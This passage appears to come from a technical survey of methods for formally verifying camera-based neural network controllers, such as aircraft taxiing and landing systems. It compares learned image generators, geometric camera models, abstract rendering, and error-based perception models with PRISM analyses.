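Both results hold for every sequence of images that the generator can make, but they do not cover camera images that it cannot make. The generator may also make images that the camera never delivers. The verifier then has to handle unnecessary cases, which may prevent a proof but cannot invalidate one.

To look for such gaps, Katz and colleagues introduced a recall metric. For each training image oᵢ, recorded in state sᵢ, a verifier finds the latent values that bring the generated image closest to it:

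dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − G(z, sᵢ)‖₂

Recall at distance r is the fraction of training images with dᵢ ≤ r. The verifier searches the whole latent range, so a large distance means that no permitted latent values reproduce the image, not just that the search missed them.

The metric clearly separated the distilled generator from the one with mode collapse. In the distilled generator's worst case, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. In the other generator's worst case, large parts of a dash were missing.

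However, a distance in pixels does not determine how the controller will react. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels have changed by about 9% of the brightness range. One of these changes might have no effect on the controller, while the other makes it steer wrongly.

Geng and colleagues found that an image generator with lower pixel error can cause larger errors in the controller's actions. They compared two generators on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill. The first was trained mainly to match pixels. Its mean squared pixel error was 0.0023, and the controller's action on a generated image differed from its action on the real one by 0.248 on average. The second was also trained to make the controller choose the right action. Its pixel error was slightly higher, at 0.0029, but the average difference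 in actions fell to 0.018.

The runway proof uses the generated images only to obtain a minimum and a maximum steering angle for each cell, so they do not have to match real images pixel for pixel. A real image is covered whenever the controller's steering angle for it lies between the two values for its cell, even if the generator could not have produced that image. Anyone with recorded images and known positions could check this directly. The check would be more informative than a pixel distance, but it would cover only the conditions in the recordings.

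The recall metric has this limit too, since it uses the generator's own training images. Akinwande and colleagues later held back 1,002 of the 10,000 images and compared generators on those. The distilled generator had a root mean square error of 0.0407 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, although it had indirectly learned from these images. A new network of almost the same size, trained without them, had an error of 0.0320. The comparison set the latent variables to the middle of their range instead of searching for the best match, so these errors are not recall distances.

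During training, each of the two latent variables ranged from −1 to 1. Katz and colleagues found from their first verification results that the generator often produced images with artefacts near the ends of this range, so they then restricted verification to values from −0.8 to 0.8. This excludes 36% of the square that the two variables span.

The cut is reasonable because images that no camera produces only make the proof harder. But it also discards any realistic images that the generator could draw only with latent values near the ends of the range. The team used the recall metric to check for this loss, and the cut did not significantly worsen recall. Without such a check, it would be easy to make almost any proof succeed by narrowing the latent range, because each cut leaves the verifier with fewer images to cover.

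### Tighter sets and larger images

The method's over-approximation was tolerable for an 8 × 16 image and a controller that steers firmly back to the centre. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) traced this over-approximation to two sources.

One-step error arises within a single control period. In the example above, the upper limit for the new heading combines the cell's largest heading error with its weakest steering correction. The controller tends to steer harder when the error is larger, so this combination may not occur in any single state. The original method does not preserve which steering angle belongs to which state, and it then encloses the result in a rectangle.

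Multi-step error arises between periods because the method replaces the rectangle with every cell it touches, even if only at a corner, and starts the next step from those whole cells.

Cai and colleagues reduced the one-step error by composition, analysing the generator, controller and dynamics as one function from the present state to the next. They first added the dynamics to the network as a further layer. This failed for the taxiing problem because the verifier's initial bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is unbounded. They then analysed the network exactly, recording which inputs lead to which outputs, and replaced the nonlinear dynamics with a linear approximation plus a margin for its largest error.

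To reduce the multi-step error, they chained two control periods into one larger network, so the analysis rounds to whole cells half as often. The second image adds two latent variables, which brings the network's inputs to six.

| | Original method | Composition | Composition and two-step unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final invariant set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
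| Time until the set stops changing | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |

The original method's final set is thus 175% larger than the two-step method's. In this rerun it took 22 seconds to settle, compared with the 16 that Katz and colleagues reported. All three methods prove that the aircraft converges to the centre, so the only gain on the original problem is a more precise answer.

The extended version of the paper (2024) describes harder variants in which this added precision determines whether safety can be proved. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the reachable sets of the original method and of composition alone extend past the runway's edge after 3 seconds, and only the two-step method proves safety. With a controller that had less training and converges more slowly, the original method fails after 15 seconds and both new methods succeed. However, the two-step method took 3,955 hours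 of computing time on the runway problem, compared with 51 for composition alone.

The second test was the braking benchmark with its 10,000 cells. In the greyscale version, the generator outputs 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixel values, 8 times as many as for the runway. In the colour version, it outputs 3,072 values, 24 times the runway number, and the controller contains attention layers, the building blocks of transformers.

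| Version | Control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe with 1 step | With 2 steps | With 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 38.7% |
| Greyscale | 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 7.4% |
| Greyscale | 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3.5% |
| Colour | 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 7.8% |

The zero in the first row is surprising, because some of the cells describe a car that is 60 metres away and barely moving. At 0.3 metres per second, the car advances 1.5 centimetres in one control period of 0.05 seconds. But the cells are 60 centimetres wide, and the analysis counts a whole cell as reachable as soon as the reachable set touches it. The set can therefore advance one cell per period and cross the full 60 metres in about 5 seconds. The original method is even looser than one-step composition, so Cai and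 colleagues conclude that it could not prove any state safe here either.

The same effect explains why a controller that reacts less often is easier to verify. At 5 Hz the car moves further in each period, so there are fewer steps at which rounding can inflate the set, though the car drives slightly worse and the number of unsafe cells rises by 4.4%.

Akinwande and colleagues later settled the greyscale version at 20 Hz completely. They followed the reachable set forward for part of the run, then worked backward from the collision states to show that the aircraft could not reach one in the remaining time. This combination decided 3,774 of the 6,536 cells they proved safe.

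Those proofs, like the ones in the first row of the table, cover a very small part of the generator's latent range. According to the extended version of the paper by Cai and colleagues, the generator's four latent inputs follow a standard normal distribution, but the verification restricts each to between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw puts all four in that range about four times in a billion, so a benchmark can have a verdict for every cell and still leave most of the generator's variation unexamined. The share of images left out could be much smaller than the share of latent values, since a generator may produce nearly the same image from very different latent values.

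### A statistical claim about the starting states

A grid over all starting states soon becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid by drawing N starting states at random and verifying each one separately for a fixed number of steps K. The verification still assumes the worst case for the latent variables, so a starting state counts as safe only if no permitted latent values at any step can lead to an unsafe state.

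If V of the N starts pass, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

P(a new start is safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

This is a standard bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true average, and it holds for any distribution of starting states. Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, so the term they subtract is 0.030. If 1,900 starts pass, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that at least 92.0% of new starts are safe. If all 2,000 pass, the guaranteed share is still only 97.0%. Reducing the subtracted term to 0.001 would require about 1.8 million verified starts.

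The weaker claim about starting states can be adequate if aircraft start from the sampled distribution. But it does not identify the remaining 3% of starts, which could all lie near the edge of the runway. The grid of Katz and colleagues, by contrast, shows exactly which cells are undecided.

Sampling alone does not make the reachable sets narrow enough for a proof, so the team also trained the controllers to be easier to verify. They took a controller that already worked, added a penalty for wide bounds on the reachable set, trained more often from initial states that were hard to verify, and gradually increased K. They tested the method on simulated taxiing, lane following and drone flight, and on a 1:10 scale car in a miniature city, for which they labelled 400 camera images by hand. Their controllers achieved higher safety bounds than controllers trained with three earlier methods.

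Unlike Katz and colleagues, Ma and colleagues also state what the generator has to achieve for a result to carry over to the camera. With h for the camera, g for the generator and ω for everything that affects the image besides the state, their assumption is

max over s and ω of ( min over z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ) ≤ ε

In words, every image that the camera can deliver lies within a distance ε of some generated image. If so, a verifier can add a margin of ε around the generated images, and its proof then also covers the camera images. Katz and colleagues computed the distance in brackets for 10,000 recorded images as part of their recall metric, but the assumption bounds its largest value over all images the camera can deliver, including unrecorded ones.

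Ma and colleagues checked the assumption by searching for the best match to each image in a test set and averaging the errors. The average fell quickly as they increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. But the assumption is about the maximum error, and a low average cannot confirm it because one badly matched image among thousands barely changes the average. The 95% confidence refers only to the sampling of starting states, and the whole bound depends on the assumption about images.

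### What the latent variables stand for

Katz and colleagues intended their two latent variables to capture the aircraft's progress along the runway, and with it the visibility of the dashes. But the training doesn't tie either variable to a distance in metres, so the range from −0.8 to 0.8 doesn't correspond to any stated stretch of runway or set of conditions.

Geng and colleagues argue that such latent variables harm verification. Because the variables have no physical meaning, their ranges must be set wide to be safe, and the verifier then has to cover far more images than the camera produces. Their own generator has no latent variables and draws exactly one image per state. On CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, this narrowed the verifier's bounds on the safety margin from a width of 0.963 to 0.014. However, the proof covers only one image per state, and the real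 image can differ from it if the dashes or the light change while p and θ stay the same.

Akinwande and colleagues kept a latent variable but made it represent the sun's altitude. For the colour version of the braking benchmark, they recorded 240 simulated drives, each with the sun at a different altitude, and trained a generator that takes this altitude as an input. The verifier then covered all altitudes from 0 to 90 degrees. When a simpler, convolutional network estimated the distance, the verifier proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the other 1,825 cells.

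Because the claim is stated for a range of sun altitudes, readers can see that it includes a low sun and excludes rain. The calculation also covers changes that cannot happen, since it allows the sun to jump from the horizon to the zenith within a twentieth of a second. But stating the range does not prove that the generator renders each altitude correctly. Akinwande and colleagues measured the generator's accuracy on simulated frames and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a camera.

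Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, although these conditions matter a great deal for networks that do the same job. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reports earlier tests of the controller they verified. In 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud, between 9 am and 3 pm, the controller always brought the aircraft to within about a metre of the centreline in 20 seconds.

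A related network called TaxiNet shows that tests in a narrow range of conditions can miss failures. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) found that it worked well in the late morning but consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, until the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, every failure they had found disappeared, so the steering rule did not cause them.

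A change in conditions can alter which starting states are safe. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), an aircraft completed its run in the morning but left the runway at night from the same starting state. Some other starting states were unsafe by day but safe at night, because darkness hid runway markings that misled the network.

In rain, a proof based on dry images is still correct for the generator, but its assumption about the camera no longer holds, so it does not establish whether the aircraft is safe. For example, if raindrops shift the estimate of p by 2 metres, the steering angle changes by about 1.5 degrees, which may take the angle outside the range that the verifier computed for the cell.

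One remedy is to record images in the rain, retrain the generator and repeat the verification with a wider latent range. Another is to limit the claim to dry weather and detect when it no longer applies. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a taxiing network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings gave much worse estimates in heavy weather. The researchers trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the same images. They used its reconstruction error as a warning signal, because an image unlike the training data should be harder to reconstruct. A safety claim that relies on such a monitor also has to account for the images it fails to flag.

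## Aircraft landing verified through the geometry of the scene

If a scene is simple enough, the rules of perspective give an exact formula for the image a camera takes in each state. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses such a formula, instead of a learned image generator, to verify a network that controls an aircraft's pitch as it approaches a runway. The camera model therefore needs no training images and has no latent variables.

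### A runway made of two lines

The aircraft's state is its position along the runway, sideways position, altitude and pitch. The runway is reduced to its two edge lines, which are 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. The camera produces a 16 × 16 image in which a pixel is 1 if an edge line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

The formula comes from the pinhole camera, the standard model of perspective. A point that lies X metres to the side of the camera and Z metres in front of it appears in the image at

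u = u₀ + F · X / Z

where u₀ is the centre of the image and F is the focal length in pixel widths. With F = 200, for example, a runway edge 20 metres to the right appears 4 pixels right of the centre from 1,000 metres away, and 8 pixels right of it from 500 metres. The vertical coordinate works the same way, and a change in pitch rotates the points before the division.

The division by Z is a problem because ReLU networks can only compute functions made of linear pieces. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by the image coordinates of a runway line's two ends, (ζ₁, ζ₂) for the near end and (ζ₃, ζ₄) for the far end. They state, without giving the proof, that each aircraft state corresponds to exactly one set of these coordinates. If so, a property proved in image coordinates also holds in metres and degrees.

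What remains is to decide which pixels the line passes through. A pixel is a small square, and the line enters it if it crosses one of the four sides. It crosses the side from corner A to corner B if its two ends lie on opposite sides of AB, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the line. Each of these tests looks at the sign of a sum, such as

O₁ = ζ₁(A_y − B_y) + ζ₂(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x

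The corners of a pixel are constants, so this sum is linear in ζ₁ and ζ₂. The tests for A and B also contain the term ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly, so the network receives it as a fifth input.

The network checks whether a and b have the same sign by computing |a + b| − |a| − |b|, which is 0 exactly when they do. For 3 and 2 this gives 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, and for 3 and −2 it gives 1 − 3 − 2 = −4. Each absolute value takes two ReLU cells, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

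The construction needs 68 cells per pixel for each runway line, or 34,816 cells for both lines, and their weights follow from the geometry. Joined to the controller, which has two layers of 128 cells, they form one network that maps the aircraft's state to its pitch command. More than 99% of the network's cells model the camera.

### From pitch commands to a safety property

The test aircraft flies on a fixed heading at a fixed speed of 25 metres per second and receives a new pitch rate every 0.1 seconds. The verification has four steps.

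1. Divide the space of image coordinates into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cubes.
2. Compute the controller's command at the centre of each cube, and assume that commands elsewhere in the cube differ from it by at most μ. This gives a graph of cubes and possible successors, like the one for taxiing.
3. Increase μ until a model checker finds that the graph violates the safety property, and keep the largest value that still works.
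4. Have a network verifier prove for each cube that the commands really do stay within μ of the one at the centre.

With this order of work, the verifier only has to confirm that the commands vary no more than a limit already known to be sufficient. It does not have to calculate exactly how much they vary, which is NP-hard.

The largest workable μ was 1.1 radians per second. Building and checking the graph took 2,000 seconds for the smallest μ and 7,000 for the largest. The network verifier took 76 seconds per cube on average, and at that rate all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give running times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, and report that the controller is safe.

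The experiment checks only whether the aircraft avoids an unsafe region around one state, at 800 metres along the runway axis and 200 metres altitude, with a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees). The model checker covers 20 steps, which is 2 seconds or 50 metres of flight. The paper also defines properties that describe a landing, such as touching the ground with level pitch before the runway ends, but the experiment does not verify them. The paper's main contribution is therefore the exact camera model.

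### Positions that produce the same image

As a camera moves, its digital image stays the same until some corner in the scene crosses from one pixel into the next. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this fact in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* to build a verifier for 3D scenes made of coloured triangles. Around each camera position is a region, described by a set of inequalities, where the image does not change and the controller therefore gives the same command. The verifier can run the controller's network once per region, without analysing its internals, then move the whole region according to the command, split the result into new regions and repeat.

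The test case was a drone that follows a road, using images of 49 × 49 pixels to choose between left, right and straight on. With this camera, the drone can move about 15 centimetres sideways before a corner 10 metres away shifts to another pixel. Hundreds of corners divide the space into much smaller regions, so the team also wrote a faster version of the method that merges regions with the same command. Of 18 reported cases, most of which started from a cube with 1-centimetre sides, this version proved 11 safe and found a collision in the other 7. Each proof took between 3 and 40 minutes.

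In seven scenes with rare collisions, random simulation found none in 30 minutes, while a search based on these regions found between 1 and 12. But the drone in the model is a single point that always faces the same way, and the obstacles do not move.

### Several objects that move separately

The landing aircraft's camera moves past a rigid scene, but *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) handles scenes whose parts move in different ways. One benchmark is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. When the first link turns by an angle θ₁, its image rotates by θ₁. The image of the second link rotates by its own angle θ₂ and shifts by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), because it hangs from the end of the first link, which is r pixels long.

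The method divides the image into objects, each with a mask giving the fraction of each pixel that the object covers. It then bounds the images that a range of states can produce.

1. **Bound each object separately.** For every pixel, an existing tool called DeepG finds two linear functions of the object's rotation and shift, one below and one above all values that the pixel can take. It fits them to sampled values and corrects them so that they hold for the whole range.
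2. **Recombine the objects.** Where an object covers a share α of a pixel, the pixel's value is α times the object's colour plus (1 − α) times whatever lies behind. If a black link covers between 20% and 70% of a pixel on a white background, the brightness is between 0.3 and 0.8.
3. **Close the loop.** A network verifier turns the pixel bounds into bounds on the action, and the dynamics turn those into a box that contains every possible next state. The procedure then starts again from that box.

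Linear functions are more informative than fixed intervals because they keep some of the connection between state and image. If a pixel darkens as the link turns from 40 to 45 degrees, the linear bounds show that the pixel is bright near 40 and dark near 45.

The other two benchmarks were CartPole and Pendulum. The controllers received colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 values. At that size, bounding the images for one time step took 4 seconds for Pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. Acrobot took 2.3 seconds at 10 × 10 pixels, so a hundred times as many pixels took about eleven times as long.

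Estornell and colleagues prove that the method is sound if the images arise as the model describes. The boxes remained useful for several time steps but then widened, especially for Acrobot's second link. They were often looser for larger images, either because such images are harder to bound or because the controllers trained on them behave less predictably. The experiments measure how tight the boxes are but do not prove a safety property.

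The method requires a known dynamics model and a scene that can be separated into objects. Simulated benchmarks with a few simple shapes meet both conditions. Estornell and colleagues say that real scenes would need further guarantees about the transfer from simulation to reality.

### Abstract rendering of learned scenes

An airport has too many shapes to describe by hand, but software can learn a 3D scene from photographs. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that outputs the colour and opacity at each point in space. In both cases, a known algorithm draws the view from any camera position.

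In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) run the rendering algorithm for Gaussian splats on a whole range of camera positions and angles at once. This gives a lower and an upper bound for each colour in each pixel, and they prove that every image from the range lies within these bounds.

The algorithm sorts the blobs and blends them from front to back. When the camera's position is uncertain, any of several blobs might be in front, and a simple calculation may treat all of them as unobstructed, which makes the pixel impossibly bright. Li and colleagues replaced the sorting with a comparison of each pair of blobs. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound for red in one pixel from 0.653 to 0.575, close to the highest value in random samples, 0.574.

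The bounds are much looser in large scenes. For an airport with 878,217 blobs and a camera rotation of at most 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees), calculating the bounds for 160 × 160 pixels took 20 minutes. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 0.40, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. In sampled images, the average gap was 0.02.

In a later paper also called *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) added NeRF scenes and passed the bounds on to image networks. In one experiment, a camera circled an object while a classifier tried to name it. They divided the circle into 62,832 intervals and tried to prove, for each interval, that the classifier correctly names the object in every image taken there. The results below are for Gaussian splat scenes.

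| Object | Intervals with only correct answers in samples | Intervals proved correct | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |

A single wrong answer rules out an interval, so the share of intervals that pass sampling is an upper bound on the share that are actually correct, and the share proved correct is a lower bound. For the truck, these bounds differ by 40 percentage points.

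The intervals are also very short, each covering about 4 millimetres of the camera's path at a distance of 40 metres from the aeroplane. A landing aircraft can vary in several dimensions at once and over hundreds of metres, which would require far too many intervals of this size. Geng and colleagues had a related problem with their learned generator, where wide cells of states produced such varied images that the bounds on the controller's actions became loose. They split those cells along the state variable that changes the action most, which may reduce the number of cells needed.

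A landing controller needs an estimate of position more than a classification of what it sees. Ji and colleagues also tested a network that estimates the camera's position relative to the aeroplane. Sampling indicated that the network's error stayed within a 20% tolerance in 52.4% of the intervals, and they could prove this for 23.3%. None of these experiments includes dynamics, so they show what a network outputs over a range of viewpoints but not where an aircraft would fly.

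### What lies outside the modelled scene

Ranges in a geometric model have a physical meaning, so a proof for altitudes between 200 and 210 metres covers exactly those altitudes. The latent range in the taxiing proof did not correspond to any stated set of conditions. If the method is sound, its bounds also contain every image of the modelled scene within the range, including images that a learned generator can miss.

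The modelled scene may be much simpler than the real one. The landing proof covers white lines on a black background, without grass, tyre marks, shadows, haze or another aircraft on the runway. A generator trained on photographs would reproduce at least some of these features. The geometric model is exact but represents fewer of them, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry list its inability to represent image noise as a limitation.

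Learned 3D scenes contain realistic textures, but a proof that uses one depends on how well the scene was learned. Ji and colleagues state that their analysis assumes an accurate reconstruction, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) lists the soundness of such scenes as an open question. A test-track study cited by Habeeb and colleagues provides some evidence of how well safety in simulation carries over to reality. Of the behaviours that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

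*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) brings the geometric approach closer to real images by allowing a limited number of pixels to differ from the ideal image. Within that limit, the method guarantees a maximum error for a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. The object must be fully visible. If other objects appear in the image, an additional detector and filter must separate them from the target.

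Santa Cruz and colleagues' guarantee also requires that camera poses producing the same image lie close together, a condition that matters for any encoder. If a symmetrical sign looks the same from two very different angles, no network can tell from one image which angle is correct, so the guarantee excludes such orientations.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a photograph. If the photographed surface is flat, a formula called a homography gives its appearance from a slightly different camera pose, keeping the photograph's texture and lighting. To bound a pixel's brightness over a range of poses, the method combines sampled values with a limit on how fast the brightness can change. For example, if the brightness is 0.5 at two angles 0.1 degrees apart and can change by at most 2 per degree, it cannot exceed 0.6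 anywhere between them.

Durand and colleagues applied this to a network that detects whether a runway is visible, and found that camera motion could make it fail. Their method assumes nothing blocks the view of the surface as the camera moves. Each proof starts from one photograph and covers only the weather and light in it.

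## Aircraft taxiing with perception summarised by its errors

Another approach treats the camera and the network as one box that takes in the true state and outputs an estimate, and it models only how the estimate can differ from the truth. Unlike learned generators and geometric camera models, it does not reproduce the camera's images. The network can be any size, and nobody has to interpret its latent vectors. However, its output must be an estimate of named quantities, and someone has to record the true values of those quantities for a set of images.

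Researchers describe perception error in three ways. A perception contract bounds the worst-case error, and a confusion matrix records how often each error occurs. A conformal set lists the states the aircraft may be in when it takes a given image, and contains the true state with a chosen probability.

### Perception contracts

An early worst-case version appears in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), which combines a learned map from images to state information with a bound on the map's errors. The dynamics there are known and linear. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) allows more general dynamics and writes the estimate as

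x̂ = q(o, e)

where o is the observation and e is an error. The verifier then has to show that the system stays safe under the worst possible sequence of errors.

Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues developed the idea of a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for such a contract. It must over-approximate the perception network in at least some of the relevant environments, meaning it must allow every estimate that the network can produce there. And if the contract replaces the network in the control loop, the system must never leave a chosen safe set.

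Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. At each step it moves back by a tenth of its estimated distance from the centreline, while the wind pushes it sideways by up to 0.5 metres. At 8 metres out, it needs a correction of at least 0.5 metres to offset the wind, so its estimate must be at least 5 metres. A contract that limits the error to 3 metres is therefore enough for safety. The contract could be looser near the centreline, where a much larger error would not take the aircraft past the 8-metre limit in one step.

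Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), for aircraft landing. The resulting proofs hold as long as the network satisfies the contract, but a finite set of images cannot show that it always does.

A shield needs an inverse contract, which maps an estimate to the states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns such contracts and uses them for control.

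### A confusion matrix as a Markov chain

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the second approach to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet takes in colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction. The team divided these ranges into five position bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and three heading bands, then compared the network's estimates with the true bands for 11,108 images.

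| True position | Images | Read as far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4% | 36.4% | 38.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Left | 2,693 | 0.4% | 36.8% | 62.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0% | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Right | 3,304 | 0% | 0.1% | 33.9% | 65.8% | 0.2% |
| Far right | 629 | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 40.4% | 35.6% |

The network almost never confuses left with right, but it often classifies an aircraft near the edge as being in the centre band. That is an error of at least 3.2 metres, so TaxiNet would break the 3-metre contract in the example above. Contracts cannot quantify how safe a system is once the network violates them, as Watson, Alur and colleagues point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, but error frequencies can.

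Each row of the matrix becomes a set of transition probabilities. At every step, the model randomly draws an estimated position and heading, using the rows for the true state. A fixed rule turns the estimates into "left", "right" or "straight on", and the aircraft moves to its next true state. Because the rule leaves no choices, the model is a Markov chain, which is an MDP with only one action in each state. In this model, a 25-number matrix for position and a 9-number matrix for heading replace the camera and a 24-layer network.

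An aircraft in the far-right band that points right has to turn left. If it goes straight on, it leaves the taxiway. The model chooses "straight on" in two cases:

- The network reads the position as centre and the heading as straight: 0.240 × 0.377 = 0.090
- The network reads the position as right or far right, and the heading as left: 0.760 × 0.107 = 0.081

The risk of leaving the taxiway in this step is therefore about 17%. In the mirror-image state, far left and pointing left, the same calculation gives only 1.6%, mainly because the network recognises a left heading in 95.7% of images and a right heading in only 51.6%. Overall accuracy, 62.4% for position and 70.0% for heading, would not reveal this difference.

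PRISM does this calculation for all states and over many steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues used it to compute the probability that an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Even for 30 steps, a query took less than 0.1 seconds.

The result is exact for the model, but the model's probabilities are estimates, so the team also computed confidence intervals for the final risk. They could compute these for at most four steps within two hours, even after removing every transition that never occurred in the data. Such transitions may still be possible, but keeping them in a smaller, three-step test made very little difference to the result.

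The model also draws each error independently of the previous one. If a network misreads 10% of images, the probability of five misreadings in a row is 1 in 100,000 under the model. But if low sun causes the misreadings, they may continue for as long as the aircraft taxis in the same direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution.

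### A guard based on the network's internal values

The team also tested whether they could detect TaxiNet's errors from its internal values. Using 5,554 other images, they trained decision trees on the values in the network's last three layers before the output. The trees produced rules that identify images on which the network is off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule, which combines eight conditions on these values, applied to 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

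The run-time guard rejects any image that matches one of the selected rules, and the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system gives up control.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Correct position band | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Correct heading band | 69.99% | 76% |
| Mean position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Mean heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |

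PRISM found a lower risk of failure with the guard. In the far-right state described above, the risk of driving straight off the taxiway falls from 17% to 11%. The guard therefore gets useful information from a latent vector with unnamed coordinates, but it still lets many wrong estimates through.

At a rejection rate of 17.9%, the calculated probability of giving up control, which takes ten rejections in a row, is about 3 in 100 million. This figure again assumes that the images are independent, but a photograph taken a moment later from nearly the same place will often have the same problem as the one before it.

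### Intervals that allow for missing data

A confusion matrix does not account for two kinds of error. Its frequencies come from a limited sample, and each is an average over a whole band, although the network may perform much worse at one end of the band than at the other. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability with an interval wide enough to cover both kinds of error.

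The test case is a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, and its perception network outputs only whether it detects the obstacle. The method divides the distance to the obstacle into bins. Suppose the network detects the obstacle in 80 of 100 images from one bin. The 95% confidence interval for the bin's average detection rate is 70.8% to 87.3%. The method then fits a curve to all the data to estimate how much the rate changes from one end of the bin to the other. If the estimated change is 5 percentage points, the method widens the interval by that amount on each side, to between 65.8% and 92.3%.

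With 20 bins, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75% to give 95% confidence in all of them at once. Bin width is a compromise, because narrow bins contain fewer images and the intervals for wide bins need more widening.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the range PRISM calculates from these intervals contains the system's true probability of safety. The proof requires an over-approximation of the controller and dynamics. It also assumes that the fitted curve does not underestimate how much the detection rate varies within a bin. They found that this assumption largely held in their tests, but did not prove it.

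The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. The model was built from 181,000 detection results. The braking system then ran 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of those runs.

The calculated range contained the measured probability of safety at every bin width. Without the extra widening, it did so only for narrow bins. An earlier method that used the observed frequencies without confidence intervals never did. The full method's ranges became very wide for large bins, which made them less informative.

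### Light and darkness

Confidence intervals do not help if the data mix conditions that should be separate. Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark groups and built a confusion matrix for each. The network recognised the heading band in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network classified its heading as left in 621 dark images and as straight in 499.

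They call a fixed number of steps under one condition a scenario. For each scenario, PRISM calculates a vector b, with the probability of failure from each starting state, and a matrix A, with the probabilities of ending in each of the other states without having failed. The failure probabilities for two scenarios in a row are then

b₁ + A₁b₂

The first term covers failures in the first scenario, and the second covers aircraft that survive it and fail in the next. The team can therefore analyse any sequence of bright and dark periods without running PRISM again. The results below cover two scenarios of 20 steps each and give the highest risk over all distributions of starting states that assign the stated start a probability of at least 90%.

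| Light | Start on the centreline, pointing straight | Start in the far-right band |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The single matrix represents light that changes at random at every step, and it gives a risk ten times too high for a bright run and far too low for a dark one. In a bright run, an aircraft certain to start on the centreline and pointing straight has a risk of 0.9%. Most of the 3.0% risk for bright runs comes from the 10% of aircraft that may start elsewhere.

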